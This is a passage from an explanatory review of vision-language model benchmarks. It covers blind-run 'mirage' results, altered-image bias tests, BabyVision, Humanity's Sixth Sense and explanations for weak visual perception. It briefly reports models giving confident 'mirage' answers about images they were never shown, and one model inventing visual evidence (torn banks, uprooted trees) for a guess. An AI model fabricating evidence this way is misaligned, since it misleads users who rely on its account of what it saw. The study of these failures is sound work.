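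| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 39.9 | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 17.7 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 18.6 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 47% | 25% |

In these nine cases the models kept 63% of their scores on average without the images, or 47% after the correction, which is still a lot for tests of vision. The paper states that the blind score was larger than the image's contribution in every case it tested, but by its own counts this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on both medical tests. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score with images on all three benchmarks and the worst without them, so in this small group the strongest model also gained the most from the images.

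In blind runs, GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they didn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it acts as if it had an image, but not when it is openly guessing. The instruction to guess may also simply reduce the model's effort. Either way, benchmark designers who screen questions by asking models to guess will miss some that models can answer without the image.

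### First place without an X-ray

The study's most quoted result comes from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice test about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Marcus writes in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that a result like this means "something is deeply wrong".

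The test is certainly flawed. The small model had trained on 100,000 examples of how the test's writers phrase questions and choose wrong options, and learning those habits was enough for it to get the highest score. The radiologists had no such training. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether the larger models used the X-rays.

### Right answers from misread pictures

A model can also misread a picture and still get the right answer. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2026) gave models 150 picture puzzles from intelligence tests and checked by hand the written reasoning of the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of its correct answers, 29.0% contained a perceptual error, such as a wrong description of a shape, and only 54.8% contained no error of any kind.

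Claude solved 41% of the puzzles, or about 62, according to the first version of Kanade and Ganu (2025), so the 29% represents only about 18 answers from a model released in 2024. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Still, a benchmark that scores only the final answer would have counted all 18 as correct.

The main part of *Do You See Me* tests perception directly, with 2,612 questions about computer-drawn shapes, letters and grids. People averaged 95.8%. The abstract puts the top models below 50%, but the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eleven models tested, average 54.5%.

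Kanade and Ganu also turned one open-ended task into multiple choice, which raised the score from 23.2% to 41.8%. They interpret the increase as reliance on cues in the format, but guessing would produce almost the same increase. A model that knows 23.2% of the answers and picks at random from four options for the rest would score 42.4% on average.

### Five-legged dogs

Altering pictures of familiar things tests more directly whether a model reports what it sees. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of dogs with five legs, birds with three, Adidas-style logos with an extra stripe, and flags and chessboards with a piece added or missing. They asked five leading models of early 2025 neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has. The models got every question right on the unaltered pictures but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered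 ones, where 75.70% of their answers were the usual number for that subject.

The perfect score on ordinary pictures is the more worrying figure for anyone who relies on benchmarks, because it doesn't show whether the model counted. A model that recognises a dog and recalls that dogs have four legs will give the same correct answer as one that counts the legs.

Poor counting explains some of the failure. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, which help a model recognise the subject, the share of usual answers fell by 40.6 points but accuracy rose by only 21.1 points, so about half of the answers that changed from the usual one were still wrong. But the information about the animals' legs did reach the models. A probe trained on the encoders' output scored 95.26%, while the full models scored 2.12%.

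*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports the same problem in GPT-5, which answered 93.2% of counting questions correctly on original pictures but only 15.1% on altered ones, where it gave the usual answer 84.5% of the time. The effect depends on the subject, since GPT-5 answered 85.1% correctly on altered industrial images.

The 17% average no longer describes the best models. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, listed ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on Vo and colleagues' test in October 2026. The questions and the method for altering images have been public since 2025, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar pictures, which would not change the models' other habits.

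### Does a high blind score mean that the model ignores pictures?

A model that can answer questions without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim models never use images. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma 3, tested without images, kept about three quarters of its accuracy on one ordinary set of open-ended questions but scored zero on questions about points in a plot. The model was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the questions.

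Phantom-0 has a similar limit. It measures whether a model admits that a picture is missing, and a model with excellent sight could still be bad at that. Ahmed and colleagues point out that ordinary training never includes a missing or mismatched picture, so a model can't learn from it how to respond to one. They trained ten models on blank and wrong pictures, with a refusal as the target answer. The models gave mirage answers to 45–88% of such inputs before the training and 3–18% afterwards. The training also led to refusals of some good pictures, ranging from 3.5% to 25% of them across four training runs of one model.

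The best evidence that models do use images comes from the mirage study. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the images. On the 428 MMMU-Pro questions that remained, the same models scored between 67% and 73% with the images. A second run without them would have scored only a little above zero, by luck. The evidence is much weaker for microscope images, because the models scored only 15–23% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, where random guessing would give 20%.

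A stronger test keeps the question the same and changes the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they then replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer changed only if the two patients differed on that finding. Comparing the two kinds of swap distinguishes a model that responds to the finding from one that responds to any change of image.

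Google's Gemma 4 26B changed 54% of its correct answers when the finding in the X-ray changed and 22% when it didn't, so it was using the X-rays, though far from reliably. For Mistral Small 4, the figures were about 15% and 14%, so its answers didn't follow the finding. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question.

Accuracy alone would have hidden this. On 452 of the questions, the finding was always present, and a text-only model that mostly answered yes scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

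Models also seem to underuse the images they are given. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each image that mattered to the question. Across six models and three benchmarks, this hardly changed the models' next-token predictions on 40–97% of the samples. On those samples, a probe could tell blurred from clear images 72–79% of the time, but the model's top choice changed in only 2–11% of cases. This gap is partly expected, because Zhang selected these samples for their lack of reaction, and some questions, such as the color of a car, can still be answered from a blurred image. Detecting blur, which is all the probe had to do, is also easier than answering the question.

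*Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a model's output doesn't reveal whether the answer came from the picture it was given.

### What a sound test needs

A sound image benchmark needs to run every model it ranks without the images as well, and to repeat those runs as models improve. MMMU-Pro had already excluded questions that text-only models could solve, but the models in the mirage study still answered 45–50% of it correctly without the images. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four conditions: image and question, image alone, question alone, and neither. All four include the answer options, so the last condition shows how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer.

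Even a careful blind run can miss patterns that a model could learn later, as the ReXVQA result showed. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes that designers look for these patterns before release. They would split the test into parts, train a text-only model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been left out once. A high score means the questions themselves contain a pattern, which designers can then remove.

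Better still is a question that a model can't get right without looking. Ye and colleagues make pairs of pictures that share a question but have different answers. In one pair, the question asks for the horizontal position of the lowest point in a plot. The lowest point sits at −1 in the first picture and at 6 in the second, and everything else is the same. With *C* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score over *N* pairs is

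$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b},$$

so a model earns credit only if it gets both pictures right. One that ignores the pictures and always answers the same question the same way scores zero.

Claims that training has improved a model's sight need the same care. Ye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on geometry problems, which raised its score on real pictures by 23.8 points. When they repeated the training with a grey rectangle in place of every picture, the score still rose by 12.5 points. For a larger model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain that training with real pictures did. When the training questions required finding a point in a plot, training with grey rectangles produced almost none of the gain.

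Altered pictures are hard to make well. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) generated 302 counting pictures, but only 110 passed review, partly because image generators also tend to draw the usual number of legs. Ordinary benchmarks have bad questions too. In an audit by Yuan and colleagues, all twelve models failed the same 695 questions. A manual check found that 27.8% of those questions were defective, for example because the official answer was wrong.

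Yuan and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer without seeing the image, that nearly every model got right, or that had defects. This left 7,262 questions, including only 15.7% of those in MMMU. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3%, but their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98), so the old benchmarks were better at ranking models than at showing how well they see. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 66.8%. It scored 82.3% on diagrams and printed text, and 40.4% on visual logic.

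## What do people see that models miss?

People still do much better than models at following a tangled line, telling whether one thing is above or behind another, and working out from a scene what has just happened. Removing guessable questions from a benchmark makes it a better test of sight, but measuring the gap between models and people requires testing people too.

Two tests from 2024 made the gap between models and people well known. *Vision language models are blind* tested models on simple drawings, with questions such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. BLINK consists of classic computer-vision problems that need no special knowledge. People scored 95.7% on BLINK, far ahead of the leading models of the time (Chen, Xie and colleagues, *BabyVision*, 2026). Researchers still use BLINK, but newer tests cover more visual skills and compare models with people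 in more detail.

### Puzzles for children

BabyVision, which appeared in January 2026, has 388 picture questions of 22 types. Chen and colleagues chose about 100 starting images after consulting textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar ones. They discarded images that depended on reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer and the reasoning. About a third of the questions are multiple choice. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered all 388. Each model's score is its average over three runs, at its highest reasoning setting if it had one.

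| Kind of task | Questions | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar shapes apart | 163 | 92.3 | 53.7 | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Following lines and paths | 83 | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 | 13.7 |
| Judging space and depth | 91 | 94.7 | 46.2 | 35.2 | 12.8 |
| Finding visual patterns | 51 | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 17.0 |
| All | 388 | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

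The paper gives Gemini 3 Pro 46.2% for similar shapes and 53.7% for space. It seems to have swapped the two figures, because only the reverse order, used above, fits the model's scores on the individual types and its overall score.

Chen and colleagues also gave a 20-question version to 80 children from one school population, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. The Decoder's news article *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* gives approximate scores from the paper's chart. Three-year-olds averaged about 40%, six-year-olds about 65% and twelve-year-olds about 88%. Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 45%, and most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds.

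Chen and colleagues go too far when they write that three-year-olds solve such tasks "effortlessly". The three-year-olds scored 40%, so the test wasn't easy for them, although the article's title suggests it was. Gemini beat them by only one question out of 20. The comparison with adults, who answered the full set, is much firmer.

### One tangle and one stack of blocks

In one BabyVision puzzle, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person can trace the cup's line with a finger through each crossing to the blue bin. Gemini 3 Pro instead described the route in words, saying that the cup's line curved down the left side, ran along the bottom and rose to the green bin. It had therefore switched to another line at some crossing. It then traced the apple core's line to the blue bin and matched the newspaper to the yellow bin, the only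 one left. It got the newspaper right but swapped the other two.

How well a model follows lines depends heavily on the puzzle. On "connect the lines" puzzles, adults scored 89.5%, GPT-5.2 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.2%. On "lines observation", Gemini scored 83.3% and GPT-5.2 55.6%, while most other models scored zero. Chen and colleagues conclude from those zeros that the models are completely unable to trace curves through intersections, but judging by the scores, this type appears to have only nine questions.

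To count the blocks in a picture, a person may have to include some that are hidden. For example, four columns of cubes might stand in a two-by-two square, seen from above one corner. The nearest column is one cube high, the two beside it are two high, and the farthest is three high. Six cubes are visible, including only the top one in the farthest column. That cube can't float, so there must be two more beneath it, making eight in total. Adults got every BabyVision question of this type right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 20.5% and GPT-5.2 got 15.9%.

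People often solve such puzzles by drawing on the picture, so Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions for three image generators, which had to mark their answers on the picture too. Google's Nano Banana Pro did best, getting 18.3% right. None of the generators solved a single maze or "connect the lines" puzzle.

Training on 1,400 similar puzzles raised the small Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues suspect the reason is that this skill is the hardest to put into words.

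### How far scores have risen since

BabyVision scores rose quickly during 2026, especially when models could run code on the picture, for example to crop, enlarge or measure it. The table combines figures from the Qwen team's page for Qwen3.8-27B and the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |
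| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | | 83.6 |
| Kimi K3 | | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 90.5 |

Claude Fable 5 scores within four points of the adults' 94.1%. But the adults presumably worked by eye, and the difference between Qwen3.8-27B's two scores shows how much the code can help.

Some of the rise may also come from practice at this kind of puzzle. Qwen3.8-27B scored 37 points higher without code than its predecessor of the same size. On two other visual tests that the Qwen team lists, one about real-world scenes and one about tasks for robots, it gained only two and three points. The older model had already scored 84.1% on the real-world test, which left limited room for improvement. But it had scored only 62.5% on the robot test, so a general improvement in sight would probably have shown up there too.

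Following lines remains difficult for models. *ResVision* (2026) describes a method that resizes images and lets a model inspect parts of them more closely. Averaged over four models, the method raised accuracy from 42% to 78% on telling similar shapes apart and from 40% to 68% on space and depth, but only from 40% to 51% on following lines and paths.

A model can come close to people on BabyVision and fail almost completely on another visual test that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions of 17 kinds, such as counting the separate regions or connected shapes in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, answered nine questions correctly, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 answered three. GPT-5.5 got two right without any pictures. The same two models scored 83.6% and 90.5% on BabyVision, but they used code there, so the scores on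 the two tests aren't directly comparable.

### What a scene only implies

BabyVision's questions are about things that are in the picture or follow directly from its geometry. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests what people infer from an ordinary scene, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone in a video stops running after a bus. Researchers at Scale AI, Elorian and the University of California, Santa Cruz published the benchmark in October 2026. It has 288 questions about photographs and 234 about silent video clips. The median clip lasts 76 seconds, and the longest 28 minutes.

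The questions fall into four domains:

- time and cause (134 questions), such as what happened before the photograph or where a moving thing is heading
- physical space (176), such as what would fit, who could reach what, or what a person standing elsewhere could see
- social understanding (110), such as what people want, believe or expect of each other
- abstract and contextual inference (102), such as which person breaks a pattern, or what would follow from a change

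Human writers produced 3,466 tasks, which three rounds of review cut to 1,164, then 559, then 522. Tasks had to test more than eyesight, so reviewers rejected any whose answer became obvious in an enlarged crop of the picture. Tasks also could not depend on calculation or specialist knowledge, and all the reviewers had to agree on the answer.

Models answer in their own words. Each task has a reference answer and a rubric with one or more criteria, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. If $p_i$ is the share of a model's attempts at task *i* that count, its score over *n* tasks is the average

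$$\text{score} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

Most models had three attempts at each task. The tasks have 723 grading criteria in all, and 71.5% of tasks have just one. Claude Opus 5 grades each answer using the question, the reference answer and the rubric, but is not given the picture or video.

### Scores by model, domain and medium

| | Time | Space | Social | Abstract | Images | Video | All |
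|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.2 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 47.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 46.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 | 47.2 | 34.8 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38.1 | 28.6 | 22.4 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 31.2 |
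| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 31.9 | 30.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, blind | 9.5 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 11.7 | 6.6 |

GPT-6 Astra led the 25 models in the paper. By late October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was first on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about four points, so the two are roughly level. Both score nearly 40 points below people.

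OpenAI's scores rose steeply in 2026, but not with every release. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0%, GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 46.6%. The smaller Luna model barely changed, scoring 21.6% in the 5.6 generation and 21.0% in the next. Anthropic's Opus models improved more evenly, from 23.5% for version 4.8 to 30.5% for version 5 and 44.6% for version 5.5.

Twenty people took part in the human comparison, and the reported counts imply that only one person answered each task. The 93.1% is therefore their combined accuracy, and the paper gives no range of individual scores. Participants also recorded how confident they were. They were unsure about 63 tasks but still got 85.7% of those right.

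Social understanding was the weakest domain for 21 of the 25 models. They averaged 24.4% on it, compared with 34.1% on the other three domains. The format may explain only about three points of this roughly ten-point gap. Three quarters of the social tasks use video, compared with 37% of the rest, and the models scored 7.3 points lower on video on average.

Nearly all the models did worse on video than on images, but they didn't all receive the video in the same form. Gemini models received the whole file. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models received still frames, two per second up to a limit of 500, and some other models could take no more than 60 or 100 frames.

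The blind run shows that models need the pictures. Without them, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6%, and it passed only four tasks on all three attempts. Most of its successes came on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a rower had passed in front of another boat or behind it. Another question mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel and asked what had caused it. The model correctly guessed a flood but made up its evidence, describing torn-away banks and uprooted trees.

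The score from guessing may be somewhat higher than the blind run suggests, because the prompt included an added instruction to admit when information was missing and not to guess. In the mirage study, GPT-5.1's blind score also changed with how the prompt dealt with the missing image. But guesses are much less likely to be right with free answers than with multiple choice, and a few extra points would hardly change the result.

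### Where the answers go wrong

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 of the models by main cause. They attribute 53% to perception errors, where the model misread something visible, and 41% to failures of what they call latent inference, where the model missed or misread something the scene only implies. In another 5%, the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

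| Group | Cause | All | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong object, person or role | 19.9 | 17.7 | 22.2 |
| Perception | Wrong size, distance or fit | 12.2 | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| Perception | Wrong direction of facing | 12.0 | 18.2 | 5.1 |
| Perception | Overlap in the picture taken for alignment in space | 9.1 | 14.6 | 2.9 |
| Latent inference | Missed the decisive cue | 21.3 | 15.2 | 28.1 |
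| Latent inference | Misread motion or sequence | 7.9 | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| Latent inference | Misread a hidden quantity, such as tension | 7.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Latent inference | Misread intent, feeling or relationship | 4.4 | 0.3 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | Three causes combined | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| None | No definite answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The first two groups together make up 94% of the errors, and some press reports wrongly treat them all as failures to see what was there. The distinction between the groups matters most for video, where latent inference accounts for 57% of the errors, compared with 26% for images.

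The line between perception and latent inference is not sharp, though. Missing the decisive cue, the most common single cause, counts as latent inference even when the cue is plainly visible. One question asks what an object in a photograph would need to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels. The object is a robot lying upside down, so someone would first have to turn it over. If all missed cues counted as perception, its share would grow to about 74%.

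Perception is still the largest group, even though the reviewers had rejected tasks that depended on eyesight alone. An inference about a scene can depend on visible facts that enlarging part of the image doesn't settle, such as which way a person is facing or how wide a gap is compared with a car. A model that gets such a fact wrong will usually reach the wrong conclusion, however well it reasons.

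The labels are only estimates. Claude Opus 5 assigned them from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, again without the picture. GPT-6 Astra's answers average about 40 tokens, too short to show much of how it reached them. A model that saw the scene correctly but reasoned badly could give the same answer as one that misread the scene, so the 5% for reasoning may be too low.

Different models also tended to fail a given task for the same reason. On tasks that at least five models got wrong, typically 80% of the failures had the same label. This may point to a shared weakness, but it may also partly reflect the method, because Claude received the same reference answer each time it labelled an error on a given task.

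### More thinking and more frames

Some models did better when they could reason for longer. When the paper's results are weighted by the number of tasks in each domain, GPT-6 Astra gained about 11 points between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5.5 about six and Gemini 3.8 Flash about three. But on questions about whether someone or something could reach a given place, GPT-6 Astra scored 22% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% at both settings.

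Guo and colleagues highlight a 14-point drop in GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about past events when it moved up one setting. But the model answered only 50 such questions, once each, so the drop amounts to seven answers and could easily be chance. The size of the remaining gap is better evidence for their broader conclusion that more deliberation isn't the main thing the models need.

More video frames helped GPT-6 Astra most. It scored 33.8% on the video tasks with at most 10 frames per clip, 45.3% with 100 and 51.7% with 500. Three other models gained six to nine points when the limit rose from 10 frames to 500, but each score has a margin of error of about six points, so only GPT-6 Astra's gain is clear.

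The benefit was smaller above 100 frames, partly because many clips were short. At two frames a second, a 76-second clip has only about 152 frames, so raising the limit from 200 to 500 changed nothing for more than half of the clips. The results therefore can't show how sampling more frames per second would affect performance on brief events.

### Looking again with tools

Guo and colleagues tried two agent harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 388 of the tasks. An agent harness is software that lets a model work in repeated steps and use tools, in this case to crop pictures, extract frames and take measurements.

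| Harness and model | Single call | In the harness | Median steps | Thinking tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 30.8 | 51.3 | 72 | 43,764 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2 | 57.7 | 57 | 42,237 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4 | 35.8 | 18 | 6,541 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 54.4 | 59.3 | 14 | 2,040 |

All four models improved, and the two in Claude Code improved most, at a much higher cost. Because each harness ran only its own company's models, we can't tell from the results how much of the difference came from the harness and how much from the model. With the tools in Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved 112 tasks that it had failed in a single call, but failed 30 that it had solved that way.

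The tools worked well when the evidence was small or brief. One question about a 20-minute silent film was what makes a man approach a couple. In a single call, GPT-6 Astra wrongly answered that the woman was watching him through opera glasses. In Codex, it found the right scene by making a sheet of small, time-stamped frames taken ten seconds apart. It then took two frames a second from that scene, enlarged one, and found that the woman had dropped her handkerchief.

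Across the four pairs of model and harness, wrong answers fell from 944 to 759. Missed cues fell from 154 to 110, and errors about size or fit from 137 to 105. But cases where a model mistook overlap in the picture for alignment in space barely fell, from 102 to 101. The harnesses fixed 24% of the original 102, so almost as many new errors of the same kind must have appeared on other tasks.

The geometry of a photograph explains why a closer look doesn't help. If a point lies a distance *X* to the side of the camera's line of sight and a distance *Z* in front of the camera, it appears in the picture at

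$$x = f\,\frac{X}{Z},$$

where *f* depends on the lens. A point twice as far to the side and twice as far away lands in exactly the same place. Cropping and enlarging change the scale of *x*, but they can't separate *X* from *Z*. Depth has to come from other evidence, such as shadows, lighting or the known size of things.

One task shows a bald man with a light bulb above his head and asks where the bulb would land if it fell. The reference answer is behind him, because the bulb lights the top of his head but not his face. Claude Opus 5 got this right in all three single calls. But in Claude Code, it measured the bulb's position in pixels, drew a vertical line down the picture and found that the line passed through the man's head. This measurement was precise but didn't show how far the bulb was behind him. The model rejected the possibility that the bulb was hanging half a metre back and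 answered that it would land on his head.

### A standard made of agreement

The choice of model as grader has a small effect on the scores. Guo and colleagues had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google regrade the answers of five models. All three graders agreed on 95.2% of the answers and ranked the five models in the same order. OpenAI's grader was the strictest, by 2.4 points on average, and no two graders differed by more than 3.6 points on any model. There was no clear sign that graders favoured their own company's models. The graders' agreement shows that the grading is consistent, but it is weaker evidence that a human would grade the answers the same way, because all three used the same rubrics and reference answers.

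The choice of tasks affects the human score more. The review removed every task on which people disagreed about the answer, so people were bound to do well on the rest. The 93.1% is how often a person gives the agreed answer when there is one, and everyday scenes are often less clear. However, the review didn't exaggerate the gap between people and models by selecting tasks because models failed them.

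Answers about people's thoughts and feelings can only be checked against other people's judgments. Guo and colleagues treat these results as a measure of agreement with their annotators, not as the truth about the people shown. They warn that a narrow group of annotators may share assumptions that others don't. In one task, the model must pick who is paying the least attention in a meeting. The reference answer is a woman looking down, though she could be taking notes. GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking at the camera.

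Some other reference answers are debatable. One question asks what caused the pile of rubble in a photograph. GPT-6 Astra suggested an earthquake and was marked wrong, because the reference answer is that the cause can't be determined from the picture. That answer is reasonable, but the wording of the question implies that the cause can be identified. Doubtful reference answers like this one could account for part of the gap. To account for all of it, they would have to affect more than a third of the tasks, but people gave the agreed answer on 93% of them.

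## Why is sight weaker than reading?

Sight is probably weaker than reading for several reasons, and different failures seem to have different causes. Researchers have proposed explanations involving almost every part of the model. The encoder may lose information that the question depends on, or the backbone may fail to use information that the encoder passes on. The model may struggle to combine facts that arrive in different forms. Its training may have taught it too little about how things look. Because it reasons in words, it may also have trouble following a shape or a path. Each explanation has some evidence, but some of the experiments appear to contradict each other.

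### Words hidden in pictures

Models fail almost completely on some pictures until someone retrains the encoder. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made a set of 490 such pictures called the Turing Eye Test. In 150, the large shapes of a scene spell out text that is easiest to read when the picture is small. Another 150 show letters bent in three-dimensional space, and 150 contain characters hidden among coloured dots, like the plates used to test for colour blindness. The last 40 each fuse several Chinese characters into one. Fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, got almost none of the pictures right. An earlier version of the study, *Pixels, Patterns, but no Poetry* (2025), also includes GPT-5, which solved 3.3% of the dot patterns on the first attempt and 16% at least once in 32 attempts.

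Gao and colleagues then trained a small Qwen2.5-VL model on three of the tasks, updating different parts of it each time. These are the percentages it got right at the first attempt:

| Part trained | Hidden text | Bent letters | Dot patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backbone | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Projector | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Encoder | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Encoder and projector | 82.0 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
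| Everything | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

Training achieved almost nothing unless it included the encoder, but this isn't true of pictures in general. In the earlier version of the study, training any part worked about equally well on three ordinary benchmarks, including one of geometry problems.

However, Gao and colleagues report that the trained encoder's gains in finding hidden shapes did not carry over to pictures in other visual styles. They suspect that the encoder memorised patterns specific to each task.

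"Losing detail" may also misdescribe the fault. Shrinking the hidden-text pictures raised accuracy. Since shrinking a picture can only remove information, the full-sized version must have contained everything the model needed. A likely reason is that the encoder works in small patches. A letter hundreds of pixels high covers many patches, each full of scenery, while in a smaller copy each patch contains more of the letter. Blurring the picture without shrinking it didn't help, which fits this explanation.

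*HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can do far worse than people on such pictures. It hid two characters in each dot pattern and compared nine models with 16 people and with ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier trained on 2,000 of the patterns.

| | Two digits | Two letters or digits |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.4 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 96.5 | 94.5 |
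| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 19.0 | 0.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.4 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 1.1 | 0.03 |

The three language models in the table read every pair of digits correctly when the digits appeared in plain white on black, so they can recognise digits but can't pick them out from the dots. Language models have similar trouble with writing that has been fused or cut up. In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), people recognised every example, while models typically got under 5% of the Chinese idioms and at most 20% of the English words.

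ResNet-50's score proves that the dots contain enough information for a machine to read them. The score can't be used to identify which part of a language model fails, because none of the tested models uses ResNet-50 as its encoder. Grover and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, partly because training didn't help. After they trained the small Gemma 3 4B on 500 patterns, it still read none of them, and its score on plain characters fell from 80% to 0%.

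Too little training seems a more likely reason. ResNet-50 went through its 2,000 patterns 30 times, for 60,000 views, while Gemma went through 500 patterns three times, for 1,500. The model that Gao and colleagues used read most of their dot patterns after suitable training of its encoder. Here too, shrinking the picture helped. On a sample of 100 patterns, going from 900 pixels across to 300 raised GPT-4.1's score from 34% to 49% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 18% to 39%.

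### Information that the backbone doesn't use

Even when the encoder represents a picture well, the picture can have little effect on the model's answer. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by answering questions directly from the encoder's output, without the backbone.

One task uses two photographs of the same scene. A dot marks a point on the first, four lettered dots mark points on the second, and the question is which letter marks the same point. Let *r* be the encoder's list of numbers for the patch under the first dot, and let $p_A$ to $p_D$ be its lists for the patches under the other four. The direct readout chooses the letter

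$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \frac{r \cdot p_k}{\lVert r \rVert \, \lVert p_k \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two lists point in the same direction. The table gives the percentages for DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without any text.

| Task | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two photographs | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
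| Which object is nearer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Same body part or component on two objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Parts with the same use | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On the first task, the full model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. It also chose each answer letter about as often with a blank image as with the photographs. Fu and colleagues then repeated the readout at later stages of the model and found that the information needed to answer generally survived the projector and most of the backbone.

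Unlike a probe, five of these six readouts needed no training; the exception was the one for depth. But the readouts have another advantage over the full model: they are given the dots' locations, while the model has to find the dots and match them to their letters. Part of the gap may therefore come from finding the dots. Consistent with this, when the researchers trained the backbone on such tasks, it began to put more weight on the dots and their labels.

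The main models in the study are also primitive by current standards. They join a frozen encoder to a 2023 backbone through a projector, the only part trained to connect the two. Fu and colleagues found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, where the encoder was trained along with the rest of the model, but those models are also old. The gap could be much smaller in a model whose parts were trained together on trillions of tokens.

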